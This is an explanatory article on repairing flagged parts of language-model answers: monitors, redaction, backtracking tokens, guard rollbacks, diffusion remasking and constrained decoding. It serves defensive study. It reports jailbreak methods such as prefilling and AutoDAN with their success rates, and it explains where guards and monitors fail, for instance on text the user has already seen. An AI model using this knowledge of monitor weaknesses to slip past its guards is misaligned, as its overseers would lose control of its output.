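# Partial regeneration of flagged model outputs: consistency, accuracy and trust

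## What is partial regeneration, and what can go wrong?

Partial regeneration replaces or removes one faulty part of a language model's answer and leaves the rest in place. A language model is a program that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A second program, or a person, inspects the answer and marks a phrase as false, unsafe or private, and the system then edits only that phrase. Microsoft and Amazon offer developers tools that do this. Editing one phrase takes little work and keeps the good text, but the sentences in an answer depend on one another, so changing one can leave those around it false or unsupported.

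### How a language model writes

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, given the user's request and everything it has written so far. The system picks one token, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. For a request x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

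P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The part to the right of the bar makes repair difficult. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for all later tokens, so an early mistake can spread through the rest of the text (*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, 2026). Researchers call models that generate text this way autoregressive. Unlike a human writer, who can go back and correct a mistake, an autoregressive model can only add more text after it (*Reviser*, 2026).

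The text a model writes after a mistake tends to fit the mistake. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "commitment trap": once a model has written an insecure line of code, it writes more code to match. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) had described something similar in question answering. After a hallucination (a fluent statement with no basis in fact or in the source), a model may add further false claims to justify it, including claims that the same model can identify as false when asked about them separately. Part of the cause may be a tendency towards coherence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes features inside its model Claude that push it to finish a sentence grammatically and consistently once it has begun, even when it should refuse.

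A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic also describes Claude choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, so an early phrase may be there for the sake of a later one. Some models write out of order. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) explains that diffusion language models start from a row of masked positions and fill in the ones they are most confident about first, using the text on both sides.

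### Monitors and flagged spans

A monitor is any program, model or person that inspects an output and marks parts of it as unacceptable. The continuous stretch it marks is the flagged span, the text before the span is the prefix, and the text after it is the suffix. A span can be as short as one word. In an example from *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026), a summary refers to employers with "twenty or more employees" where the source has "four to fifteen", and the span to flag is "twenty". The detector in *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) has to quote each wrong span verbatim from the answer, so any later editing step can search for that exact string.

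Monitors also differ in when they check the output. A stream guardrail, as *FreoStream* (2026) calls it, checks each token as it appears and blocks the answer at the first unsafe one. Because it has no access to later text, it is prone to blocking harmless text on sensitive subjects and missing some attacks. A monitor that checks the finished answer has the whole context, but by then the model may have written several sentences that depend on the error.

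Suppose someone planning a party asks an assistant whether a hall is big enough, and the assistant replies, "The hall holds 240 people. All 210 guests will fit. You do not need a second room." After the third sentence, the monitor checks the venue's records and flags "240", because the true figure is 180. By then, the suffix contains two conclusions that depend on the number. There would have been no suffix if the monitor had flagged the number as soon as it appeared.

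### The range of responses

The system can respond in several ways. The table puts them roughly in order of how much text they discard.

| Response | What the party planner might read |
|---|---|
| Label the span | The hall holds 240 people [conflicts with the venue's records]. All 210 guests will fit. You do not need a second room. |
| Redact it | The hall holds [removed] people. All 210 guests will fit. You do not need a second room. |
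| Delete the sentence | All 210 guests will fit. You do not need a second room. |
| Replace the number and keep the suffix | The hall holds 180 people. All 210 guests will fit. You do not need a second room. |
| Rewind to the number and write on from there | The hall holds 180 people. Your 210 guests will not fit. You need a second room or a larger hall. |
| Regenerate the whole answer | With 210 guests you are 30 over the hall's limit of 180, so look for a larger venue. |
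| Refuse | Sorry, this question cannot be answered. |

The rows for rewinding and full regeneration show the outcome a designer would hope for. Neither method guarantees it.

Labelling marks statements without changing their wording. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* describes a button that colours a statement green when Google Search finds similar content, and orange when it finds conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some tools don't show the reader a label at all. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a "detect" mode that gives the developer a record of the problem and shows the user the original text.

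Redaction removes the span and leaves a visible mark in its place. AWS, for example, replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. Deletion removes the span without leaving a mark. The developer toolkit Guardrails AI has a "fix" option that can work this way. An example in its *OnFail Actions* shows a toxic-language filter turning "damn you!" into "you!", which no longer makes sense. In the hall answer, deleting only "240" would leave a broken sentence, so a well-designed tool would delete the whole sentence.

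Replacement fills the gap with new words and keeps the text on both sides. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a tool that compares an answer with source documents and corrects what conflicts with them. In one example, the tool changes an interest rate in the answer from 5% to the source's 4.5%. This closely resembles the hall case, but each documented example is a single sentence (about a patient's name, the date of a battle or a product version), with nothing after it that depends on the corrected detail.

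When no source supplies the missing words, a model can write them by infilling, which means generating a span that fits both the prefix and the suffix. Ordinary left-to-right models do this poorly unless developers train them for it. *EFIM* (2025) describes the usual training method, which is to cut a document into three parts and move the middle to the end, so that the model processes both sides before it fills the gap. In the hall example, the suffix is a bad guide because "All 210 guests will fit" makes the model likely to choose a number of at least 210, whether or not the hall holds that many.

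Rewinding discards the span and everything after it. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for image descriptions. When a checker judges that an object the model has just mentioned is probably not in the picture, the system returns to the start of the mention, bars the object's name and its synonyms, and has the model continue from there. Developers can also train a model to trigger the rewinding itself. However, barring a word doesn't supply the right one. If "240" is barred, the model can still write 230 or 250, and it needs some source for 180 to reach the good ending in the table.

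Regenerating the whole answer also discards the prefix. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* describes a "reask" option, which sends the model a new request that includes information about the failed check. Refusal leaves the question unanswered, at least by that model.

How a system delivers text also limits the choice. Many assistants stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them, and a system cannot remove words already on the screen without the user noticing. Of the standard actions in the Guardrails AI toolkit, only logging the failure and raising an error work on a stream, which rules out fixing, filtering and asking again. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a system that also handles streamed answers differently. If a safety classifier stops one of the company's models partway through an answer, and the developer has set up a fallback, a second model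 takes over. When the answer is streaming, the second model continues from the partial text. Otherwise, the system drops the partial text and the second model answers without seeing it.

### Why designers want local repair

The most obvious reason to regenerate only the flagged part of an output is to keep the rest. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, imagine a model that writes pages of accurate, helpful code and one offensive comment. In an earlier safety method called resetting, the model emits a special token that discards everything written so far and starts again. That makes sense when the whole answer is harmful, but here it would discard pages of good code because of one comment.

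Local repair also saves computation. While a model writes, the system stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache. To rewind, Yang, Liu and colleagues crop this cache back to the last good token, so the model does not have to reprocess the text up to that point. According to Yang, Wei and colleagues, a separate repair tool that rereads the finished program does work in proportion to the program's length, while a model that patches its own code as it writes does extra work only in proportion to the patch's length. A ten-token patch would then add about as much work to a program of 200 tokens as to one of 20,000.

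Another advantage of replacement over deletion is that the result should still read as prose. When Microsoft launched its correction tool, katelynrothney (2024) wrote on the company's blog, in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, that customers had been asking what they could do besides block flagged content, and that filtering could leave the remaining text incoherent.

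These arguments all assume that the fault can be fixed without changing the text around it. That is usually true of a rude comment in a page of code, but not of the number in the hall answer. If a monitor flags only "240", the flag doesn't indicate that the surrounding text needs to change too.

### Four problems

The first problem is that changing or deleting one claim can break the logic of the text. A dependent claim is a statement whose truth or justification rests on another statement in the same text. "All 210 guests will fit" depends on the capacity of the hall, and the advice about a second room depends on the guests fitting. The model wrote both sentences as a continuation of "240", and they stay unchanged when the system replaces it with "180", so the text contradicts itself. Deleting the number removes the contradiction but arguably leaves the planner worse off, because both conclusions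 are still false and the planner has lost the one number that could have been used to spot the errors. Some systems therefore filter out dependent claims along with the flagged one.

A text can be consistent and still be factually wrong, as the original answer about the hall was. After the number changes, any conclusions left over from the old one are stale errors, and a monitor that looks for a matching line in the venue's records may find nothing there about 210 guests. Repair can also introduce new errors. A correction copied from an outdated document is itself outdated, and Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and current. A model that has to make the passage consistent might also change the wrong number: "The hall holds 180 people. All 180 guests will fit." The two sentences now agree, but there are 210 guests. Changing text that should have stayed the same is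 called a collateral change.

Removed content can also return. If the system goes back to "The hall holds" and resamples (draws a new random output from the same model at that point), whatever made "240" likely the first time is still there. The user's message may have contained the figure, or the model may already have been heading for a reassuring answer that the number supported. Even if the model doesn't try again, a reader can sometimes infer the missing part from the text that remains. A planner who reads "[removed] people" followed by "All 210 guests will fit" can work out that the missing number was at least 210. This hardly matters for a hall's capacity, but it would for a patient's name, and *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) applies infilling to that kind of guess. A flag can recur for similar reasons. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched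 models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that a user who returns to the first model after a block may be blocked again while the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history.

The last problem is misplaced trust. Microsoft's tool makes its correction before the user sees the original sentence, so the page may not show that a passage was ever in doubt. When the tool came out, the technology news site The Decoder noted that critics might see in it a "false sense of safety". A visible mark helps, but it can also mislead. Google's colour scheme leaves a statement unhighlighted if the tool lacked the information to evaluate it or did not treat it as a factual claim, and a hurried reader could easily assume the statement had passed the check. If only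 "240" is highlighted in orange, the sentence about the guests appears to have no problem. Anthropic's apps show a notice when a second model takes over and label the answer with that model's name, so the planner would know which model had answered but would still have to work out whether 210 people fit in the hall.

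## How does a system rewrite a flagged passage?

Safety training mostly works by making a model less likely to write harmful text. The model still writes some, and once it has begun a harmful answer, it tends to continue. Since 2024, researchers have built several systems that let a model withdraw text it has already written. These systems differ in whether the model or a separate guard flags the text, and in whether the model can still read the withdrawn text while it writes the replacement.

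### Models that withdraw their own text

An early method, resetting, could only restart the whole response. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a special token called RESET to a model's vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows. In one of their examples, a user asks for a manifesto urging union workers to violence. An ordinary model writes it, while the model trained to reset gets as far as "Sure," then resets and asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

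The user never sees the bad start, but it stays in the model's context, which Zhang and colleagues suggest can help the model write a safer second attempt. The method allows one reset per answer. An earlier idea was a backspace token that deletes one token at a time, as often as needed, but a single reset is easier to teach with standard training methods.

To teach the reset, the researchers took prompts that came with both a safe and an unsafe answer. They cut the unsafe answer off at a random point where a safety classifier already judged it unsafe, and trained the model to follow that fragment with RESET and the safe answer. This stage did not train the model to write the fragment itself, which would have made harmful openings more common. After this stage alone, a model built on Meta's Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts. Adding preference tuning, which teaches a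 model from pairs of better and worse answers, raised the figure to 49.9%.

With both stages, the Llama model gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 test prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model tuned on the same data without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. The method did best against prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Prefilling worked 85.0% of the time on the plain Llama model and 2.6% of the time on the resetting one. AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces long, natural-sounding prompts, still succeeded against the resetting model 37.0% of the time.

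The model reset on half of its test prompts, but a plain model answers only one in twenty of them unsafely, so the resets probably discard a lot of harmless text. On the test prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word they could keep, and the system produced about 12% less usable text per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely recovered most of the lost speed with similar safety. On ordinary requests, the model almost never reset.

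Starting over is poorly suited to a fault deep in a long answer. In BSAFE (2025), Sel and colleagues let the model go back to any point. The model writes a marker that means "backtrack", then copies the harmful passage word for word to identify what to cut. It then writes a second marker and a replacement, and continues the answer. The original passage stays in the model's context, so the context then holds the harmful text twice. Each safety policy has its own marker, so a developer can make one kind of correction more or less frequent, or switch it off for a medical researcher who needs medical detail.

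Sel and colleagues tested this on 100 answers that begin helpfully and turn toxic partway through, with the attacker writing everything up to the first part of the toxic passage. An ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases, a resetting version in 45%, and the BSAFE version in 9%. The comparison favours BSAFE because its 128,000 training examples, like the test answers, started well and then turned harmful. But BSAFE also did well on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests from other researchers, where the rate fell from 61.0% to 5.7%.

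BSAFE training seems to make a model's everyday answers worse, though it did not lower maths scores. The Gemma model solved 66.6% of a set of school maths problems after the training, against 66.4% before. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports a comparison of everyday answers. A stronger model compared the answers of a model trained on data made the BSAFE way with those of an ordinary model, and the ordinary model won 71.8% of the comparisons. The training answers were generic, and the BSAFE-style model had apparently learned to write like them. A maths test would not detect this because it checks only whether the final number is right.

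The 2026 method changes both the marker and the training. Instead of copying the flagged passage, the model writes a token for the type of violation, then a token that means "backtrack by X", where X is a number of tokens. The delivery software removes the last X tokens from the user's view and then shows what the model writes next. A small buffer keeps the removed words from briefly appearing on screen. Corrected answers were on average 72.6 tokens shorter than under BSAFE, which saves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. However, the model has to count correctly, because part of the violation remains if X is too small and good text is removed if X is too large.

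For training data, the researchers started from good answers by the model itself and inserted a harmful passage into each. They therefore knew exactly where the cut should fall and how the text should continue. This removed almost all of the quality loss, and the new model won 49.4% of comparisons with the ordinary one. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scores well. Another language model acted as critic:

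| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrote a clean answer | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and left it in | −1 |
| Withdrew text that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Withdrew a violation and continued safely, coherently and usefully | +1 |
| Withdrew a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

Training here rewards coherence, which encourages the model to make the new text follow from the text before the cut. Neither the reset method nor BSAFE scored coherence during training.

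The finished models complied with harmful requests from a collection of real chats 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for ordinary models. When Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens in one of the new models, its failure rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for an ordinary model on the same test. Most of the benefit therefore came from withdrawing bad text, and the first drafts had become only a little safer. Scores on four general benchmarks barely changed. Training took about 800 GPU-hours per model. A much weaker critic, with 82% accuracy instead of about 98%, raised the failure rate to only 2% to 4%.

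All three methods depend on the model detecting its own faults. Zhang and colleagues point out that unsafe text is often easy to spot once it is written, but that false statements and reasoning errors may be harder to spot. For example, a model that wrongly states that a hall holds 240 people may have no information that contradicts the figure.

### A guard that rolls the text back

An outside guard removes the need for the model to catch itself, and it works on models whose developers never trained them to backtrack. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a loop that runs while the model writes:

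1. The system hides the newest b tokens from the user in a buffer. Older tokens stream to the screen as usual.
2. After every b/2 new tokens, a guard model reads the request and the whole answer so far, including the hidden part, and judges it safe or unsafe.
3. If the verdict is unsafe, the system empties the buffer and rolls the model's key-value cache back by b steps.
4. The model fills the buffer again, usually with some extra steering. The loop ends when the guard passes the text or after N attempts.

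The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with b = 40 and N = 5. Without intervention, 12.28% of its answers to a set of safety prompts were harmful. The table compares several ways of filling the buffer after a rollback. Quality is the percentage of comparisons that the answers won against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The wait is the average number of tokens for which the user sees nothing new.

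| After the rollback | Harmful answers | Quality | Wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample again with no other change | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Favour tokens that a reward signal rates as safer | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Start the new text with a fixed apology | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Push away from an uncensored model's choices | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Have the model criticise its own flagged text | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

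Simply retrying up to five times helped surprisingly little, reducing the harmful share from 12.28% to 10.06%, a relative drop of less than a fifth. The model often continued in a similar way because the request and the opening of its answer were unchanged. To do better, the system had to change something about how the model continued.

One way to do that is contrastive decoding, the fourth row of the table. At each step, the system subtracts an uncensored version's scores for the possible next tokens from the model's own scores, so tokens that the uncensored version scores highly become less likely. When Hu and colleagues applied this at full strength to every token of every answer, harmful answers fell to 6.55%, but quality fell to almost zero. Applying it only after a rollback produced safer and far better-written answers. This is good evidence for repairing answers locally rather than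 treating the whole answer as suspect.

To generate the self-criticism, the system shows the model its own flagged answer in a separate prompt and asks for a brief criticism that starts "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". That text then fills the buffer and steers whatever follows. The user reads the buffer next, so they would presumably see the answer break off into an apology, although the paper describes the whole process as invisible to them.

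Enlarging the buffer reduced harmful outputs more than adding retries did. With a 20-token buffer, Hu and colleagues allowed up to 28 retries, and the harmful share levelled off at around 4.5%. With a single retry and a buffer of up to 60 tokens, it fell to about 1.0%. This is probably because a rollback can't reach text the user has already seen. If an answer turned harmful 50 tokens ago, a 20-token rollback leaves that turn in place, and every retry continues from it. The longer buffer meant a wait of about 120 tokens, or 2.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second, some of it before the first word appears. Quality also declined gradually as the intervention grew.

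The guard also adds time because it rereads the answer at every check. Hu and colleagues tried a faster variant that rolls back once, then applies the correction to the rest of the answer without further checks. With contrastive decoding at full strength, this variant cut harmful answers further, to 3.54%, and reduced the wait to 40 tokens. Quality dropped from 49.63 to 45.41 because the correction also distorted text that had nothing wrong with it.

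### Why the cache has to match the text

CARE rolls back the cache as well as the text because the model chooses each new token using the cache, which stores results for every earlier token. If the system deletes a passage from the display but not the cache, the model continues as though the passage were still there.

Let x be the request, k the text the system keeps, and d the deleted passage. After a full rollback, the model chooses its next token from P(next | x, k). If only the display changes, it chooses from P(next | x, k, d), while the reader sees only k. Suppose a tool changes "The hall holds 240 people" to "The hall holds 180 people" on the screen as soon as the monitor flags the number, but the cache still contains 240. The model will probably write next that all 210 guests will fit, and the reader will see a contradiction that the model could not have avoided.

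If the model has already written past "240", removing only the stored results for that number is not enough. The results for each later token depend on the tokens before it, so the entries for "people" and everything after it were computed partly from the old number. The system has to recompute everything from the edit onwards. CARE avoids this problem because its rollback always removes the end of the text, which leaves the cache exactly as it was before the model wrote the removed part.

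The reset method and backtracking feedback seem to break this rule, since both leave the bad text in the context, and Sel and colleagues state that the cache is not rolled back. Both methods still work because a marker follows the bad text, and training has taught the model that the marker cancels what came before. A model without that training would treat the passage as part of its answer. Even a trained model still has text in its context that the reader never saw, so it might write "as mentioned above" about something missing from the reader's version. Among the self-correcting methods, the only safeguard against this is the coherence score in the 2026 training.

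### Leaving the fault in view

Keeping the bad text in the context helps with some faults, such as errors in code, because fixing a line usually requires seeing it. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before the final answer and usually draft their code inside it. Across six open models, between 52.4% and 99.8% of the lines in the final programs had already appeared word for word in a draft. On average, the models then wrote between about 200 and 6,000 more tokens of working before delivering anything, which leaves time for a checker to step in.

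The checker parses the code as it arrives. After each complete statement, it looks for faults that fit within one statement, such as a weak encryption function. When a function or block closes, it looks for faults that span several lines, such as user input that reaches a database query unchecked. If a rule matches, the system stops the model and inserts a short warning that names the weakness, quotes the offending code and suggests a fix. The model then continues from the warning. The system discards nothing, so the faulty draft, the warning and the repair all stay in the model's working, and the user receives the final program. The cached results also stay valid, so the model has to process only the new warning.

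Han and colleagues ran this on two models, using tasks where the unaided model had written insecure code at least once in five tries. Without help, 4.5% to 14.4% of the programs were both secure and working. With the warnings, 72.8% to 98.1% were. The usual alternative, scanning the finished answer and asking the model for a new one, reached 67.2% to 96.1% but used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens. The warnings increased the token count by 10% to 60% compared with no repair. Scanning took at most 3.2% of the generation time.

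They also tested a version closer to CARE, which cut the draft back to the last code boundary before inserting the warning. This made no significant difference for the Qwen model. For the Gemma model, the share of secure and working programs fell from 88.3% to 79.7%, and the average number of tokens per run rose from 4,811 to 7,609. Leaving out the suggested fix caused much larger drops, of 20.2 points for Qwen and 25.9 for Gemma.

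CARE's results also suggest that a system needs to steer the new text as well as erase the fault. Erasing and resampling alone achieved little, and adding steering brought larger gains. The steering didn't have to explain the fault, since contrastive decoding, which gives the model no information about it, cut harmful answers almost as much as self-criticism did. The subjects are very different, and nobody has tested the two designs against each other. The case for erasing is probably strongest where the bad text would lead the model to write more of the same, as half-written bomb-making instructions would.

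The headline figures for SecReason depend on an unusually good checker. Han and colleagues had an AI agent write the security rules from programs that the two models had produced for the same set of tasks, and the rules caught 99.7% of the insecure programs. Rules written from half of the tasks caught 7.0% of the insecure programs from the other half. With standard public rules, only 27.7% of the Qwen programs and 23.2% of the Gemma programs were secure and working after repair. That is still better than no repair, but most insecure programs never triggered a warning.

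Repair also broke some programs. Of the 120 failures under the full system, 110 were programs that didn't work and 10 were insecure. In 58 cases the model had rewritten its code to call functions that were missing from the installed libraries or that it used incorrectly. When a warning arrived in the middle of an open code block, 72.4% of runs ended well, compared with 89.4% of other runs. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that a model would do worse when interrupted halfway through a function.

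False alarms did less harm when they arrived during generation than when they prompted a repair of the finished answer. Han and colleagues wrote deliberately bad rules that flagged harmless code in fifteen tasks. Warnings during generation raised the share of broken programs by at most 4.0 points, while regenerating the finished answer raised it by up to 10.7. In the runs they examined by hand, the model openly rejected 45% of the mistaken warnings it received mid-draft. When the same complaint came as a new request after the answer was finished, the model accepted it 75% of the time and began removing harmless code.

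### Why a guard needs to read ahead

*FreoStream* illustrates the weakness of streaming guards with the phrase "how to overdose". A guard may block the answer at "overdose", even though the next few words would have shown that the passage is about preventing overdoses.

A simple comparison of guards doesn't clearly show how much judging early reduces accuracy. In the *FreoStream* tests, a small streaming guard wrongly refused 28.37% of sensitive but harmless requests when GPT-4o was writing the answers. A guard of the same size and family that waited for the full answer wrongly refused 17.09%. But it also let through 30.27% of attacks, against 17.18% for the streaming guard, so it may have wrongly refused fewer requests because it was more lenient.

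*FreoStream* provides a cleaner test because it changes only one part of a single guard. It adds a module that runs whenever the guard flags a token. The module roughly predicts the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole, and gives a second verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Although the module only guesses at the later text, adding it cut the share of harmless requests wrongly refused from 28.71% to 7.20%, while successful attacks rose only from 12.03% to 12.51%.

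Holding text back lets the guard read what actually comes next instead of guessing. CARE's settings keep each token in the buffer for 40 steps and run the guard every 20, so the guard checks each token alongside at least 20 later tokens before the user sees it. The delay also lets the system delete a fault from its beginning. Without a buffer, the guard can only stop the output, which leaves the user with a sentence that breaks off just after the offending word.

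A system can also hold back less. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes a filter for fixed patterns that decides, before releasing each small chunk of text, whether that chunk would complete a banned combination. Suppose the rule forbids any answer that contains both the word "color" and the word "shape". The text arrives in four chunks:

| Chunk | What the filter finds | Action |
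|---|---|---|
| "color" | The word "color", unless more letters follow | Release |
| "s " | The word was "colors", so there is no match | Release |
| "color " | The word "color", now certain | Release |
| "shape" | Both words | Withhold and stop |

Later text can undo an early match, as the second chunk does here, so the filter must distinguish provisional matches from certain ones. Frost proved that the filter makes the same decision at every chunk as a program that rereads the whole answer, and found no disagreement in more than 200,000 test cases. For an answer of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, the filter took 30.2 milliseconds and rereading took 96.6. With 512-character chunks, rereading was faster.

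That guarantee covers only the exact patterns on the list, so a paraphrase gets through. Everything before the final chunk also gets through, and in the example the reader already has "colors color" on the screen. The filter ends the answer there without repairing it. It takes little enough compute to run as a final check behind a guard like CARE's, but replacing a passage without the user noticing requires a buffer long enough to hold the whole passage, so the user waits longer.

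### Models that can refill any position

All the systems above work on models that write from left to right, so any repair has to begin at the end of the text. Diffusion language models, which fill in a row of masks in any order, don't have that limit. If a word is wrong, the system can in principle turn it back into a mask and have the model predict it again, while keeping the text on both sides.

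When a diffusion model fills several positions in the same step, it chooses each word independently of the others, so the words may not fit together and the output often needs repair. LLaDA2.1, an open diffusion model, therefore has a built-in editing stage that overwrites a word when the model gives another word a probability above a threshold, normally 0.5.

That rule can leave obvious mistakes in place. Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, gives the example "He felt very purple." The model assigned "purple" a probability of only about 0.00002, but several other words would have fit, including "sad" at 0.12 and "happy" at 0.11. Because none reached 0.5, "purple" stayed. The rule can also act too soon. In another example, the correct answer was 857, and the model had written the 8 with little confidence. At that stage it gave 6 a probability of 0.64, so the rule replaced the correct digit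 with a wrong one.

Remasking separates the decision that a word is doubtful from the choice of a new one. The system checks only the probability of the current word. If that falls below a threshold, the system masks the word, and the model fills the position in a later step, when more of the surrounding text has settled. In the example of the number, the system masked the 8 and later restored it with a probability of 0.94. In the meantime, a mask does less harm than a wrong word because it has no meaning of its own to influence the model's choices elsewhere. To prevent endless loops, the system limits how many times it can reopen each position and how many positions it can reopen at once.

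Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, compared remasking with direct replacement on 17 benchmarks, using the smaller version of LLaDA2.1. Remasking scored higher on 15 of them, although eight of those gains were below one percentage point. The largest gain was on a programming test, where the score rose from 76.83% to 80.49%, or six more problems out of 164. Yao also compared the two approaches when both used the same method to find doubtful words. Remasking did better than direct replacement with every detection method tested, so its advantage doesn't come only from finding more errors.

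Remasking needed between 2.0 and 3.1 times as many passes through the model as direct editing, because the model has to fill every reopened position again. On a set of school maths problems, the answers took 2.2 times as long. The model still needed fewer passes than a left-to-right model on ten of the 17 benchmarks, but not on the other seven.

The benefit may also depend on the set-up. In *Targeted Remasking*, Yao reports a gain of 5.92 points on CMATH, a set of Chinese school maths problems. In most of the errors, the model's working was right but it garbled the final answer, and remasking fixed 59.4% of them. This is close to an ideal case for local repair, since everything around the fault is correct. But in *Remask, Don't Replace*, the same model gained only 0.09 points on CMATH, from a starting score of 92.26%. The two papers used different limits on remasking, and such a high starting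 score must have left few garbled answers to fix.

In practice, LLaDA2.1 can refill only positions in the current block, because it writes in blocks, typically of 32 tokens, and freezes each one before starting the next. The block is therefore roughly equivalent to CARE's buffer. If a monitor flags something three paragraphs back, a diffusion model of this kind has to either discard the later blocks as well or keep them and risk a contradiction.

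Using remasking for safety would also require a different way of finding faults. The test in both papers is whether a word is improbable given the words around it, but a harmful sentence is not improbable in a harmful answer, nor is a false number that the rest of the text agrees with. Once the model has written "All 210 guests will fit", a false capacity of 240 looks plausible, and the test would miss it. An outside guard could choose which positions to mask instead, but refilling, like infilling, tends to produce words that agree with the surrounding text, so the guard would also have to mask the sentence about the guests.

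## How does replacing a passage change what the model would have said?

A system that discards a flagged passage usually keeps the text before it, so the new passage has to continue an opening that originally led to the discarded one. This can make the model use wording it would otherwise almost never produce, even when the new text breaks no rule. Most of the experiments use exact rules, such as a ban on one letter or on nonexistent programming functions, because these make the effect easiest to measure.

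### The ideal to compare against

A model assigns some probability to every possible answer. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, define the ideal repair as the model's own distribution with the forbidden answers removed and the rest rescaled to add up to one. For a permitted answer w, this is

P_ideal(w) = P(w) / (the sum of P(v) over all permitted answers v)

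and for a forbidden answer it is zero. Every permitted answer grows by the same factor. If the model was three times as likely to write one permitted answer as another before the ban, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

The ideal measures how faithful a repair is to the model, not whether the answer is true. If a rule bars 240 from the hall answer, the ideal increases the shares of 180, 230 and 250 in the same proportion, so a repair can match it perfectly and still be wrong. The ideal is useful because any departure from it is a side effect of the repair method that the rule didn't require.

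### Barring one token at a time

The usual way to enforce an exact rule is constrained decoding. At each step, software finds the next tokens that would immediately break the rule, sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) note in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that commercial and open-source tools both use it widely because it is simple, even though it can distort the model's distribution. As a form of repair, it rewinds as little as possible, because the system discards one token and keeps everything before it.

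Melcer and colleagues show the distortion with a model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, under a rule that bans AA:

| Output | Model alone | Ideal | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| BA | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Constrained decoding lets the model start with A half the time, because an A on its own breaks no rule. Since AA is forbidden, B must come next, so AB gets all the probability that AA would have had. Ideally, that probability would be shared among the three permitted outputs.

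The distortion gets worse when the forced continuation is unlikely. Suppose the model almost always follows A with another A, and follows it with B only once in 10,000 times. The ideal probability of AB is now about 0.0001. Constrained decoding still produces AB half the time, about 5,000 times as often as it should, because the model still opens with A half the time and can then continue only with B.

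Something similar happens with real code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked a model for the function that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer had, 19.21% to the correct modern name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does a different job. Under constrained decoding, `matrix_power` became the most likely output, at 57.70%. The software let the model write "matrix" because other valid names start that way, and blocked "rank" only when the model reached it. By then the model could no longer switch to `linalg.matrix_rank`, which starts differently.

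The distortion can also make a model fail to follow the user's instructions. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then used constrained decoding to allow only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Many of the allowed strings end in 1, but only 30% of the outputs did. About half the time, the model started with 0, which forced it to output 00000.

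The missing ingredient in all these cases is what Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call future validity. For a candidate token y, this is the probability Φ(y) that the model, writing freely after y, would finish with a permitted output. The ideal chooses each token in proportion to

p(y) × Φ(y)

where p(y) is the model's ordinary probability for the token. In the two-letter example, half of what follows A is forbidden and nothing that follows B is, so Φ(A) is 1/2 and Φ(B) is 1. The products are 1/4 and 1/2, and the ideal opens with A one time in three. Constrained decoding in effect treats Φ as 1 for every allowed token. It is therefore exact only when every allowed token has the same chance of ending well.

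Nie and colleagues used total variation distance to measure how far constrained decoding is from the ideal distribution. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it was 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets, an extreme case because the model hardly ever writes such strings without a rule requiring them. For small sets of valid JSON, a common format for structured data, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

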